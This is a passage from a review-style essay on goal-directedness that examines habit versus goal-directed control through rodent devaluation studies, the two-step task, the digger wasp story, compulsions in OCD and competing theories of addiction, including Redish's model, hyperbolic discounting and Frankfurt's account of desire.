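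Contingency degradation separates the two kinds of control less clearly. Suppose a press produces a pellet half the time, so pressing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth nothing. If free pellets then arrive half the time when the rat waits, pressing has no advantage, and a model-based rat should stop as soon as it notices. A model-free rat still has a stored value of 0.5 for pressing. But if it also stores a value for waiting, the free pellets will gradually raise that value to 0.5 too.

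The model-free formula also does not explain why long training produces habits. The stored value levels off at 1, so it is almost the same after a thousand rewarded presses as after a hundred. Something else has to shift control away from the model-based calculation. Many psychologists think repetition itself strengthens a direct association between the situation and the response.

### The two-step task

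Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that can detect both kinds of control in people. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, used a version with 200 rounds. In each round the player picks one of two abstract pictures. The left one leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and otherwise to an orange one, while the right one usually leads to the orange screen. Each screen offers two more pictures, each of which pays 25 cents with a probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

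The informative rounds are those in which the player reaches a screen by the unusual route. Suppose every option has so far been worth 0.5, and a player picks the left picture, reaches the orange screen and wins a coin. If a coin is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, a model-free player raises the stored value of the left picture to 0.6 and so picks it again. A model-based player instead raises the value of the orange screen to 0.6. The left picture is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and the right one 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so this player switches to the right picture.

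| Last round | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, coin | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual route, coin | repeat | switch |
| Usual route, no coin | switch | switch |
| Unusual route, no coin | switch | repeat |

A player's model-free score is the overall effect of winning on the tendency to repeat a choice. The model-based score is how much that effect depends on the route. The scores are separate, so a player can be high on both or low on both. The devaluation test can't distinguish strong habits from weak goal-directed control, because both lead to more responses for a devalued outcome.

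Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices. They also measured activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that earlier research had linked to model-free learning. The signal there reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as the choices did, so the two may be less separate in the brain than in the formulas.

The scores also need careful interpretation. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players little incentive to be model-based, so a low model-based score may mean that someone couldn't plan or that they saw no reason to. The model-free score is an even more doubtful measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people with higher model-based scores adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted.

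### Attempts to train habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that overtraining produces habits in people, as it does in rats. Their participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips, for one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group. The study had only 31 participants, and for some years it was the only one of its kind.

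De Wit and colleagues then ran five experiments with 304 people in total. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if training made no difference to people's sensitivity to devaluation than if it did.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
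| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Winning symbolic coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

The coin and snack experiments provide moderate evidence that the extra training had no effect, while the shock and noise experiments provide hardly any evidence either way. In the noise experiment, the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with half as much.

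Most participants remained in control of what they did. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants they had done so. Participants then responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist and 2% less to the signal for the other. In every experiment, participants still responded somewhat for devalued outcomes, especially the snacks. This could be a sign of habit, but it did not increase with more practice.

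Perhaps the training was still too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit (range 18 to 254). Rats that can choose between two responses also stay goal-directed after long training, and three of the five experiments offered such a choice. In Tricomi's study, the noise and stress of the brain scanner may have made it harder for people to think about what they were doing. An action can apparently come to feel more automatic without becoming less sensitive to its outcome. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, participants who trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, but they adjusted to devaluation as well as the others.

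Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding on a task after a single session of about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version of that task and about 30% in another. They have not yet tested whether the task predicts habits in everyday life.

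### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a favourite example of mindless repetition. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she never learns to pull the cricket straight in. Dennett used this story for about thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

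Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result each time. But Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, and after two or three attempts those wasps dragged their crickets straight in. In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days. She stopped inspecting after they had moved her prey four times on one day and seven times on another. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, from whom Dennett and Hofstadter took the story, left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source described it immediately after Fabre's.

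Jane Brockmann's 1985 test of 31 wasps is the most systematic that Keijzer found. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times that she moved the prey, while ten eventually pulled it in from one of the new positions. Five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So some wasps do get stuck repeating the inspection, but this is not a fixed property of the species.

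A wasp that repeatedly re-enters her burrow may have good reason to. For some wasps, the visit is part of bringing in the prey, because they turn round inside the burrow so that they can pull it in. A visit may also reveal parasites. Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest helps the wasp deal with prey that can easily get stuck there.

The experiment also doesn't test sensitivity to the value of an outcome. The cricket is just as useful to the wasp's offspring after the fortieth move as before the first. The wasp shows a great deal of persistence by dragging it back each time. A wasp that never leaves the loop lacks plasticity, because she doesn't switch to a shorter way of reaching the same result. To test for habit, an experimenter would have to make the cricket worthless, for example by removing the need to feed the larva, and see whether the wasp still brought it in.

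Gerard Baerends, whose work Keijzer also describes, studied a wasp that supplies several nests with caterpillars over several days. When he changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest before her morning inspection, she adjusted how many she brought, sometimes into the next day. Yet the same species could repeat its routine for dragging a caterpillar into the nest up to twenty times when he moved the caterpillar. A single score for the whole animal would hide the difference between her flexibility about how much food to provide and her rigidity about how to get it into the nest.

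### Slips of action in obsessive-compulsive disorder

A compulsion is an action that a person keeps repeating despite harm or against their own judgement. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash their hands until they bleed, although they know that so much washing makes no sense. Some psychologists think that compulsions are habits that no longer depend on the purpose they first served.

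*Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 patients with 30 healthy people. The participants learned which of two keys opened each box on a screen. Every box had one fruit on the front and another inside, which earned points. The researchers then told them that two of the six fruits inside the boxes would now lose them points, and showed the closed boxes in quick succession. Participants had to avoid pressing a key when the box contained one of those two fruits. Twenty people from each group took this test.

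| Measure | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct keys during training | 72% | 77% |
| Knowledge of the correct keys (out of 2) | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Knowledge of the fruit inside (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.43 |
| Responses for valuable fruits | 77% | 72% |
| Responses for devalued fruits | 64% | 40% |

The difference for devalued fruits was large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Patients with more severe symptoms also held back less selectively (the correlation was −0.56). But the samples were small, and 19 of the 21 patients were taking medication.

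The patients knew nearly as well as the others which key to press, but they knew much less about what they would get. Someone who doesn't know that the box with grapes on it contains cherries won't know to stop responding to it when cherries lose their value. The patients' slips could therefore come from poor knowledge of outcomes rather than unusually strong habits. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a review, favours this explanation, partly because patients also do worse on a decision task that gives them no chance to form such habits.

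Poor knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes a contingency degradation experiment in which patients reported that their action had less effect than before, but still did not adjust their behavior.

Gillan and colleagues also studied avoidance, which is closer to real compulsions. Patients and healthy volunteers learned to press a pedal to prevent a shock, and the researchers then disconnected one of the electrodes. After three training trials per signal, the two groups did equally well. After thirty more, the patients pressed the pedal unnecessarily more often than the volunteers. It looks as if habits form faster in people with OCD, but De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed the same habits, which only the healthy volunteers could override.

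Brain imaging in a follow-up study seems to support weak goal-directed control, rather than strong habits, as the explanation for the patients' excessive responses. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that these responses were associated with overactivity in the caudate nucleus, which earlier work had linked to goal-directed behaviour. The patients showed no such difference in the putamen, which researchers associate with habit. However, a weak system would not obviously be overactive. The commentary *Failure Modes of the Will* accepts as reasonable the explanation that the patients were trying and failing to overcome their habits.

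### Compulsion as a search for safety

Cognitive-behavioural theories, which underlie much psychological treatment of OCD, by contrast treat compulsions as actions with a concrete goal, such as avoiding harm (*Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*). On this view, a person who washes for an hour is trying to prevent an infection, or perhaps just to relieve unbearable anxiety.

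Under the model-based formula, pressing a pedal for a disconnected electrode could be goal-directed. Suppose someone thinks there is still a 2% chance of a shock, and that the shock would be as bad as the effort of 100 presses. Not pressing is then as bad, on average, as the effort of 2 presses, while pressing takes the effort of only 1. People in these experiments do have some doubts. In de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment, healthy students rated their confidence that the signal was now safe at about 85 out of 100 on average.

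When researchers asked patients why they kept responding, many said things like "I thought I might still be shocked". *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* treats such answers as irrational beliefs, because they contradicted the patients' own earlier ratings. On this account, which reverses the usual order of events, the habit creates an urge and the person then invents a fear to explain it. *Failure Modes of the Will* also argues that mistaken goals probably did not cause the responses, since patients had understood the situation as well as healthy people had.

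That reply covers only half of the formula. Two people can agree that a shock is very unlikely and still differ in how much they dread it, and the one who dreads it more has more reason to press. So equal understanding doesn't rule out a goal. To rule one out, researchers would also have to measure how bad each person expected the shock to be and how much relief pressing brought.

The fruit game avoids this problem, because nothing in it was dangerous and players lost points for unnecessary responses. The patients' slips in the game are therefore better evidence of weak goal-directed control. But pressing a key for worthless cherries isn't a compulsion, and a patient who has trouble adjusting to new rules in a game could still wash for a reason.

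Results from the two-step task also complicate the habit theory. Voon, Baek and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance*, compared patients with OCD and healthy volunteers on versions where players tried to win rewards and versions where they tried to avoid losses. The patients' choices were more habitual than the volunteers' when they played for rewards, but not when they tried to avoid losses. If compulsions are avoidance habits, one would expect the difference to be at least as large when players were trying to avoid losses.

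Treatment results also don't settle whether compulsions are habits or goal-directed. In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological therapy, patients face the things that trigger their compulsions and practise not responding. Both the urges and the obsessive thoughts then weaken. This should happen if the habit was producing the thoughts, but also if the patient was trying to prevent a disaster and has now found that it doesn't occur.

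Both theories could be partly right, since a person might choose a goal out of habit and then pursue it with care. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues mention evidence that selecting goals can itself become habitual. For example, someone might feel compelled to be clean whenever they come home, but plan intelligently how to get past a locked bathroom door. The same may be true of drug-seeking in addiction.

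### Compulsivity in the general population

People with OCD often have other disorders too, so it can be unclear which symptoms a laboratory result reflects. In their 2016 study, Gillan and colleagues therefore used questionnaires to measure how severe each participant's symptoms were. They recruited the participants online without screening them for psychiatric disorders, and had them all play the two-step game.

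Among the first 548 people, those who scored one standard deviation higher for OCD symptoms had model-based scores about 14% lower. This result was barely statistically significant, but it recurred in a second group of 1,413 people. Higher scores for eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction were also associated with weaker model-based control, while scores for depression and anxiety were not.

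The researchers then looked for patterns in the second group's answers to 209 questions, without using the results of the game. They found three dimensions: anxiety and depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. The model-based score was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase on the compulsive dimension. Neither other dimension predicted weaker model-based control.

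This difference is reliable but small. Compulsivity accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's measured model-based scores, by a rough conversion from the published statistics. Somebody two standard deviations above average in compulsivity would still have about two thirds of the average score. Age weakens the connection further, since older people had lower model-based scores but also fewer psychiatric symptoms.

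The game may also measure people's willingness to engage with it, not only their ability to plan. People who agreed with statements such as "I do not like puzzles" also had lower model-based scores, and Gillan and colleagues think these answers reflect that willingness. This is a serious concern because the original game rewarded planning so little. Participants' model-free scores were unrelated to any of the questionnaires. This doesn't rule out a role for habit in compulsion, because model-free scores don't predict how people respond to devaluation.

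*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* extends the result to 285 patients diagnosed with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. High compulsivity scores predicted weaker goal-directed planning, but a diagnosis of OCD did not. The deficit therefore seems to be linked to compulsivity in general. Earlier studies could not show whether it was specific to OCD because they compared patients with healthy people.

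A recent review, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, argues that weak goal-directed control and reliance on habit need not be rival explanations. A person who is less guided by the outcomes of their actions may fall back on what they have practised most. This is plausible, but to test it researchers need a measure of habit that doesn't automatically rise when goal-directed control falls.

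### Persistence without sensitivity

Rats provide the best evidence that persistence can rise while sensitivity to outcomes falls. An observer who assumed that a rat's goal was to obtain pellets, and measured how reliably it worked for them after they had lost their value, would rank an overtrained rat above a briefly trained one. Measuring how the rats responded to the change in value would reverse the order. Dung's goal-directedness dimension, which places goal-directed control at the top, would also rank the overtrained rat lower.

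Both rankings use the same presses, so counting continued pressing as both persistence and insensitivity measures the same thing twice. A better experiment would measure persistence separately, for instance by blocking the lever while the rats still valued the pellets and timing how soon each rat went back to it. If the overtrained rats returned sooner, and later ignored the loss of the pellets' value, their persistence would have increased while their sensitivity to the pellets' value decreased.

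The evidence in people is weaker, and some of it points the other way. In the mobile game that succeeded in producing habits, the most engaged players trained more and received more rewards than the rest, yet they were more likely to remain goal-directed, meaning sensitive to the game's outcomes. So although longer training can make people less sensitive to outcomes, those who persist more are not necessarily less sensitive.

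The claim remains a reasonable hypothesis for compulsion. People who report more compulsive behaviour use a model slightly less when they choose, but the online study measured both at about the same time. Weak planning might allow compulsions to develop, years of compulsions might weaken planning, or something else might cause both. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to follow people from before their compulsions began.

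## Addiction as a test of the single scale

A person with an addiction may pursue a drug with more persistence and ingenuity than they ever gave to a job, while wishing they could stop. If goal-directedness is a single quantity, addiction must have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged in this person, and the main theories of addiction differ on which. According to one, drug users lose goal-directed control. According to another, they keep it but value the drug too highly when distressed. According to a third, they come to want the drug whether or not they enjoy it.

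### From action to habit to compulsion

*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) describes and criticises the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins's account of addiction as a progression through three stages. At first, people take a drug for its effects. With repetition, places and objects associated with drug use start to trigger drug-seeking directly, regardless of how much the person now values the drug. Bad experiences with the drug can still weaken this habit, but in the last stage they no longer do. Everitt and Robbins call this last stage compulsion. Their use of the term is narrower than "continuing despite harm" because it also specifies why the person continues.

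Four animal experiments provide the best evidence for the second stage. The animals learned one response for a drug and another for food, in separate sessions, and the experimenters then devalued each reward. The animals responded less for the devalued food but just as much for the devalued drug. Hogarth doubts that this tells us much about people, who have many other things they could do and usually get the drug they seek. Rats that can choose between two levers in the same session usually remain goal-directed, and the habits vanish as soon as the response delivers the devalued drug again.

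Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues looked for compulsion in 2004 by letting rats inject themselves with cocaine for months. They measured three signs of addiction, which *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* describes:

- whether a rat kept responding when a signal showed that no cocaine was available;
- how many responses it would make for a single dose;
- whether it kept responding when a shock to the feet came with the drug.

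After 100 days of cocaine, 20% of the rats kept responding despite the shocks and also showed the other two signs, according to the review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*. No such group appeared after 40 days. In a later experiment described in the same review, seeking cocaine led unpredictably to a shock on half of the trials, and all the rats with only a brief history of cocaine stopped seeking it.

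The 20% figure gives some support to a single scale. If a rat shows a sign when it scores in the top third of rats on that measure, three unrelated signs would occur together in only one rat in 27, or about 4%, so the signs seem to be related. But all three are forms of persistence, and none tests whether a rat can find a new way to get cocaine.

Hogarth also objects that a rat may accept shocks because it values cocaine highly, not because it is insensitive to harm. He found 15 studies that measured both how well rats withstood punishment and how much they valued the drug. The two were related in 11 studies and unrelated in four. But five of the 11 selected their addicted rats by Deroche-Gamonet's three signs, one of which is how hard a rat will work for the drug, so some relation was bound to appear. Without those five, the count is only six to four, though some studies also reported a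 direct correlation, which doesn't have this problem.

### "Wanting" without liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain addiction as a problem of motivation. According to their theory, first published in 1993, repeated, intermittent drug use makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this change lasts for months or years after they stop. The theory also holds that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward and its cues, but not liking, the pleasure of having it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull can act without conscious desire.

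The separation of "wanting" from liking came from an unexpected experimental result. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste, much as babies do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of their dopamine in the relevant regions still reacted normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths, although they never ate or drank voluntarily. Most researchers in the 1980s thought that dopamine caused pleasure, which implied that destroying the dopamine system would remove this reaction.

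Studies of people provide similar evidence. In one laboratory, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Parkinson's drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors can cause strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop, in up to 45% of patients.

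In the most extreme case, experimenters stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. On a measure of behaviour such as MEG, touching the rod would count as a strongly pursued goal. Yet the shocks were as unpleasant as ever, so the rats were not pursuing the rod for anything good it gave them.

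Robinson and Berridge reject a simple division of behaviour into goal-directed action and habit. An animal that keeps seeking a devalued reward may do so because a cue still makes it "want" the reward. They also think addiction can be compulsive without carrying a person off like the strong wind in Aristotle's example of compulsion. A starving person, for example, responds to threats and prices and can refuse food many times, but few could refuse it every time. In their words, such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

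Hogarth objects that people with more severe dependence do not reliably react more strongly to drug cues. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which each one-unit rise in measures of cue response and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Both findings could be true, because what triggers a relapse need not determine how severe an addiction is.

### Puzzles for cocaine

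Experiments that produce cocaine-seeking habits usually make rats repeat one response many times. In *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, rats pressed a lever through 21 sessions in which every tenth press produced a drug-related cue and cocaine came only after 15 minutes. People who buy illegal drugs, however, have to find money and a seller and agree on a price, often in new circumstances each day.

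Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, tried to reproduce this variety. For 20 days, 34 rats had to solve a new puzzle each day, up to ten times, using a lever, a wheel and a hole they could poke their noses into. In one puzzle, a rat had to press the lever four times and then turn the wheel twice. If it pressed a fifth time or poked its nose into the hole, it had to start again. Each solution gave the rat five minutes of access to cocaine, followed by a 25-minute wait.

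The rats improved during each day but started over the next, and even late in a session only about 45% of their responses were correct. They nevertheless developed signs of addiction. They took more cocaine as the weeks passed, worked harder for each dose and, after a period without cocaine, pressed vigorously for a light that had accompanied the drug. Singer and colleagues conclude that addiction-like behaviour doesn't require a habit of seeking the drug.

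Five of 15 rats were classed as prone to addiction because each was in the top third on at least two of three measures. About four would qualify even if the measures were unrelated, so the differences on other tests are more informative than the count. The five rats had also begun to work faster at the puzzles, and they responded much more to the light than the other ten did.

Singer and colleagues found that injecting a dopamine blocker into the ventral striatum reduced cocaine-seeking in rats. In the dorsal striatum, a low dose increased seeking and a high dose had no effect. This contradicts the habit theory's claim that control moves from the ventral to the dorsal striatum, at least for rats that can't rely on a routine.

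However, Singer and colleagues never devalued the cocaine. They tested devaluation on 12 other rats, which solved similar puzzles for sweet pellets and slowed down after eating their fill. When the researchers left out the tones that marked each completed step, the cocaine rats almost stopped solving the puzzles. Singer and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to consequences, but if the tone had become a trigger for the next step, a rat acting from habit would stop too. The experiment shows that rats can be flexible about how to get cocaine, but not that they would stop solving puzzles if cocaine lost its value.

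### Choice under distress

Hogarth's own theory is that drug-seeking remains goal-directed. People vulnerable to addiction already place a high value on the drug, and distress or withdrawal raises that value until it temporarily outweighs their other goals.

One of his main experiments combined devaluation with a change of mood. Smokers learned to choose between a response that earned tobacco points and one that earned food points, and then smoked until they wanted no more. The experimenters put some in a good mood and others in a bad one, and tested their choices without feedback. Smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before. Those who reported that their mood had worsened chose it more, although they had just smoked. In another experiment, depressing statements increased the choice of alcohol among people who said they drank to cope.

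Hogarth also collected the laboratory tests of habit in drug users:

| Type of test | Support habit theory | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation, people | 3 | 8 |
| Two-step task, people | 4 | 5 |

In all three devaluation tests that supported the habit theory, the drug users, or the more dependent ones, also knew less about the rules of the task. Hogarth thinks they had lost interest in the task. This is plausible because in each test they knew less about which response went with which signal, and people acting from habit should know that well. But in two of the tests they also knew less about which outcomes to expect, and knowing what an action leads to is one half of goal-directed control. If drug users often fail to learn what their actions lead to outside the laboratory too, their goal-directed control is weaker, whatever the cause.

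The count also weights small and large studies equally, and four of the eight negative devaluation tests involved young adult smokers who were not in treatment. A study of 127 student drinkers, who chose between points for alcohol and points for food, supports Hogarth's view better. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often, but they were as ready as the others to switch to food when the food reward grew or the alcohol was delayed.

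Distress probably doesn't explain every addiction. Many studies have found that severely dependent drinkers' desire to drink increases no more in a bad mood than other drinkers' does. The effect is stronger in people who have psychiatric symptoms or who drink to cope. Many studies also link trauma or depression to dependence through coping, but most are cross-sectional, so they can't establish which came first.

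*Does compulsion explain addiction?* criticises both sides of the debate. It argues that a shift towards habit need not produce compulsion, and that the brain systems for habit and goal-directed action overlap too much to be strictly separated. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) replies that the critics stress the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and neglect what the two have in common.

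### When something else is on offer

In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Other experiments use such choices to identify the rats that prefer cocaine. In *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food* (2013), Perry, Westenbroek and Becker gave rats some sessions with only cocaine, some with only food pellets and some with both, and used a preference for cocaine as a marker of addiction-like behaviour.

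In laboratory studies, people also choose a drug less often when the alternative reward is larger, or when the drug takes more effort or comes later. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues assigned 40 people with cocaine dependence to behavioural treatment with or without vouchers. Patients could earn the vouchers with drug-free urine samples and exchange them for goods. Of the patients offered vouchers, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others.

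These results count against the idea that addiction makes people insensitive to everything but the drug, and suggest that persistence depends partly on what else is available. In one of the rat studies that Hogarth lists, rats that kept taking the drug despite punishment were no more likely than other rats to choose the drug over the company of another rat.

### Redish's error signal

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) describes models of addiction that have treated drugs as overvalued goods, as substances that shift the body's natural set points, and as a source of faulty learning. The neuroscientist Redish proposed an influential model of faulty learning in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004).

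The model extends the model-free formula, which changes a stored value V by a fraction α of the error δ:

V ← V + α·δ, where δ = γ(R + V′) − V

Here R is the reward, V′ is the value of the situation that follows, and γ reduces the value of rewards that take time to arrive. Dopamine is thought to carry the error signal. Once the animal predicts a reward correctly, δ is zero and learning stops. Redish assumed that a drug also produces dopamine directly, by an amount D that no prediction can cancel:

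δ = max[ γ(R + V′) − V + D, D ]

Suppose a drug has a natural reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, γ is 1, α is 0.1 and D is 0.2. V reaches 1 after about 17 doses. If the drug merely added D to the error, V would level off at 1.2, where the error is zero. But the second term in the brackets keeps the error at 0.2 or more, so every further dose adds at least 0.02 to V. After another 100 doses V is about 3, and after 1,000 more it is about 23. An alternative worth 5 would at first be valued well above the drug, but about 200 doses after V reaches 1, the drug would be valued more highly.

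The formula makes the drug's immediate harms irrelevant. If a shock accompanies the drug and R falls to −10, the first term is strongly negative, but the error is still 0.2 and V continues to rise. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that punishment does affect animals early in their drug use, and that they become insensitive to it only later. Even after 100 days, most of Deroche-Gamonet's rats did not tolerate the shocks.

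Redish's model also makes a testable prediction about *blocking*, which *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then accompanies the tone, the animal learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no prediction error to learn from. In Redish's model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so if a drug replaces the food, the animal should keep learning about the light.

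Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction with cocaine in 2007. Over five sessions, one group of rats heard a tone with each injection and another group received injections without a signal. Both groups then had five sessions with the tone and a light together. Afterwards, only the rats that had first received injections without a signal learned to press a lever to turn on the light. The tone had blocked learning about the light in the other group, contrary to the prediction. In 2014 Adi Jaffe and colleagues reported that blocking was absent in rats that responded at high rates for nicotine, so the prediction may hold for some drugs or some animals.

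Other evidence supports the model's premise better than its conclusion. *Disordered gambling* reports that dopamine cells in animals taking cocaine respond to both the cue and the drug, although results in people are less clear. A dopamine response may therefore persist without making the drug's value rise indefinitely. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, later attributed addiction more broadly to a decision-making system that can fail in several ways.

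### Preference reversal

A person can also act against their own plans without any fault in learning. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people and animals discount future rewards hyperbolically. In the usual formula, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience (and D no longer refers to dopamine). Suppose that drinking on Friday is worth 50 to someone when Friday comes, that staying sober is worth 100 on the following Monday, and that k is 1.

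| Day | Value of drinking | Value of staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Wednesday | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Thursday | 25 | 20 |
| Friday | 50 | 25 |

On Tuesday the person sincerely intends to stay sober, but by Thursday they intend to drink. Only the time left until each reward has changed. If each day of delay instead took 10% off a reward's value, sobriety would be worth about 1.46 times as much as drinking on every day in the table, so the person would never switch.

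On Tuesday, the person may foresee the switch and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes people sick if they drink alcohol. They are planning competently to block a goal that they will pursue competently on Friday. A score for the whole week would average these two pursuits and could make the person look aimless.

Preference reversals can have causes other than discounting. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end. They attribute this to the cabin, which signals that smoking is impossible, but discounting could also explain it, since cigarettes are getting closer. A worsening mood could also reverse preferences. Steep discounting is common among people with addictions, but it is still unclear how much it leads to drug use and how much drug use leads to it.

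### Frankfurt's three addicts

Each of these theories explains what moves a person to take a drug. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), asked instead how the person stands towards being moved in this way. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A *second-order volition* is the wish that a particular desire be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt compared three people with the same physical addiction:

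- The *unwilling addict* wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. When it loses, they feel that a force other than their own will has moved them.
- The *willing addict* is glad of the desire for the drug. If it faded, they would try to restore it.
- The *wanton* simply follows the strongest desire and doesn't care which one that is.

Frankfurt allowed that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what they want. So someone can plan well without reflectively endorsing their desires. An observer who saw only how well each addict obtained the drug might not be able to tell the willing, unwilling and wanton addicts apart.

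Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a person can be a wanton about their first-order desires, they can also be a wanton about their second-order ones, and it is unclear why the higher desire should count as more their own. A third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. Watson thought this gave up the idea that higher-order desires matter in themselves, and he proposed that a person's own standpoint lies in what they judge to be good.

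Under hyperbolic discounting, someone may also be an unwilling addict on Tuesday and a willing one on Friday. We could take the calmer judgement as the person's real view, but we would need an argument for that, since people can be calm and mistaken. We may therefore have to measure endorsement over time, because a single interview could be misleading.

### Scoring addiction

The next table compares a person's behaviour around a drug with the same person's behaviour before the addiction. "Breadth of goals" means how much goals other than taking the drug still influence what the person does. The entries are inferences from the theories, not ratings made by their proponents.

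| Dimension | Habit to compulsion | "Wanting" | Choice under distress | Redish's model | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | higher | higher | higher | higher | high, but interrupted by resolutions |
| Plasticity | lower | not reduced | not reduced | no clear prediction | not reduced |
| Planning | lower | not reduced | not reduced | no role | not reduced, but plans reverse |
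| Sensitivity to outcomes | lower | lower for pleasure, partly kept for costs | not reduced | lower for harms | high for near outcomes, low for distant ones |
| Breadth of goals | narrower | narrower near cues | narrower in distress | narrower with use | narrower near the drug |
| Reflective endorsement | open | open | open | open | changes with time |

All five theories agree that people return to the drug and that it displaces other goals, though they differ about when. These two scores are also the easiest to check by observing how someone lives.

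The theories differ on plasticity, but observing behaviour can settle the question. People who find new ways of getting money and drugs have high plasticity, whatever mechanism produces it. The habit theory can still explain how someone lights a cigarette after a meal without noticing, since that routine hardly varies. Plasticity therefore differs between seeking a drug and taking it, and a single value for the person would hide that difference.

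How we assess planning and sensitivity to outcomes depends much more on which theory of addiction we accept. Someone who drinks after every argument might do so from habit, because the glass triggers "wanting", or because they expect alcohol to relieve their distress. We would need an experiment such as devaluation to distinguish these explanations, and the results of existing experiments conflict. None of the theories determines reflective endorsement, because a person can approve or disapprove of a desire whether it comes from habit, a sensitised dopamine system or distress.

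### Strong pursuit of a bad goal

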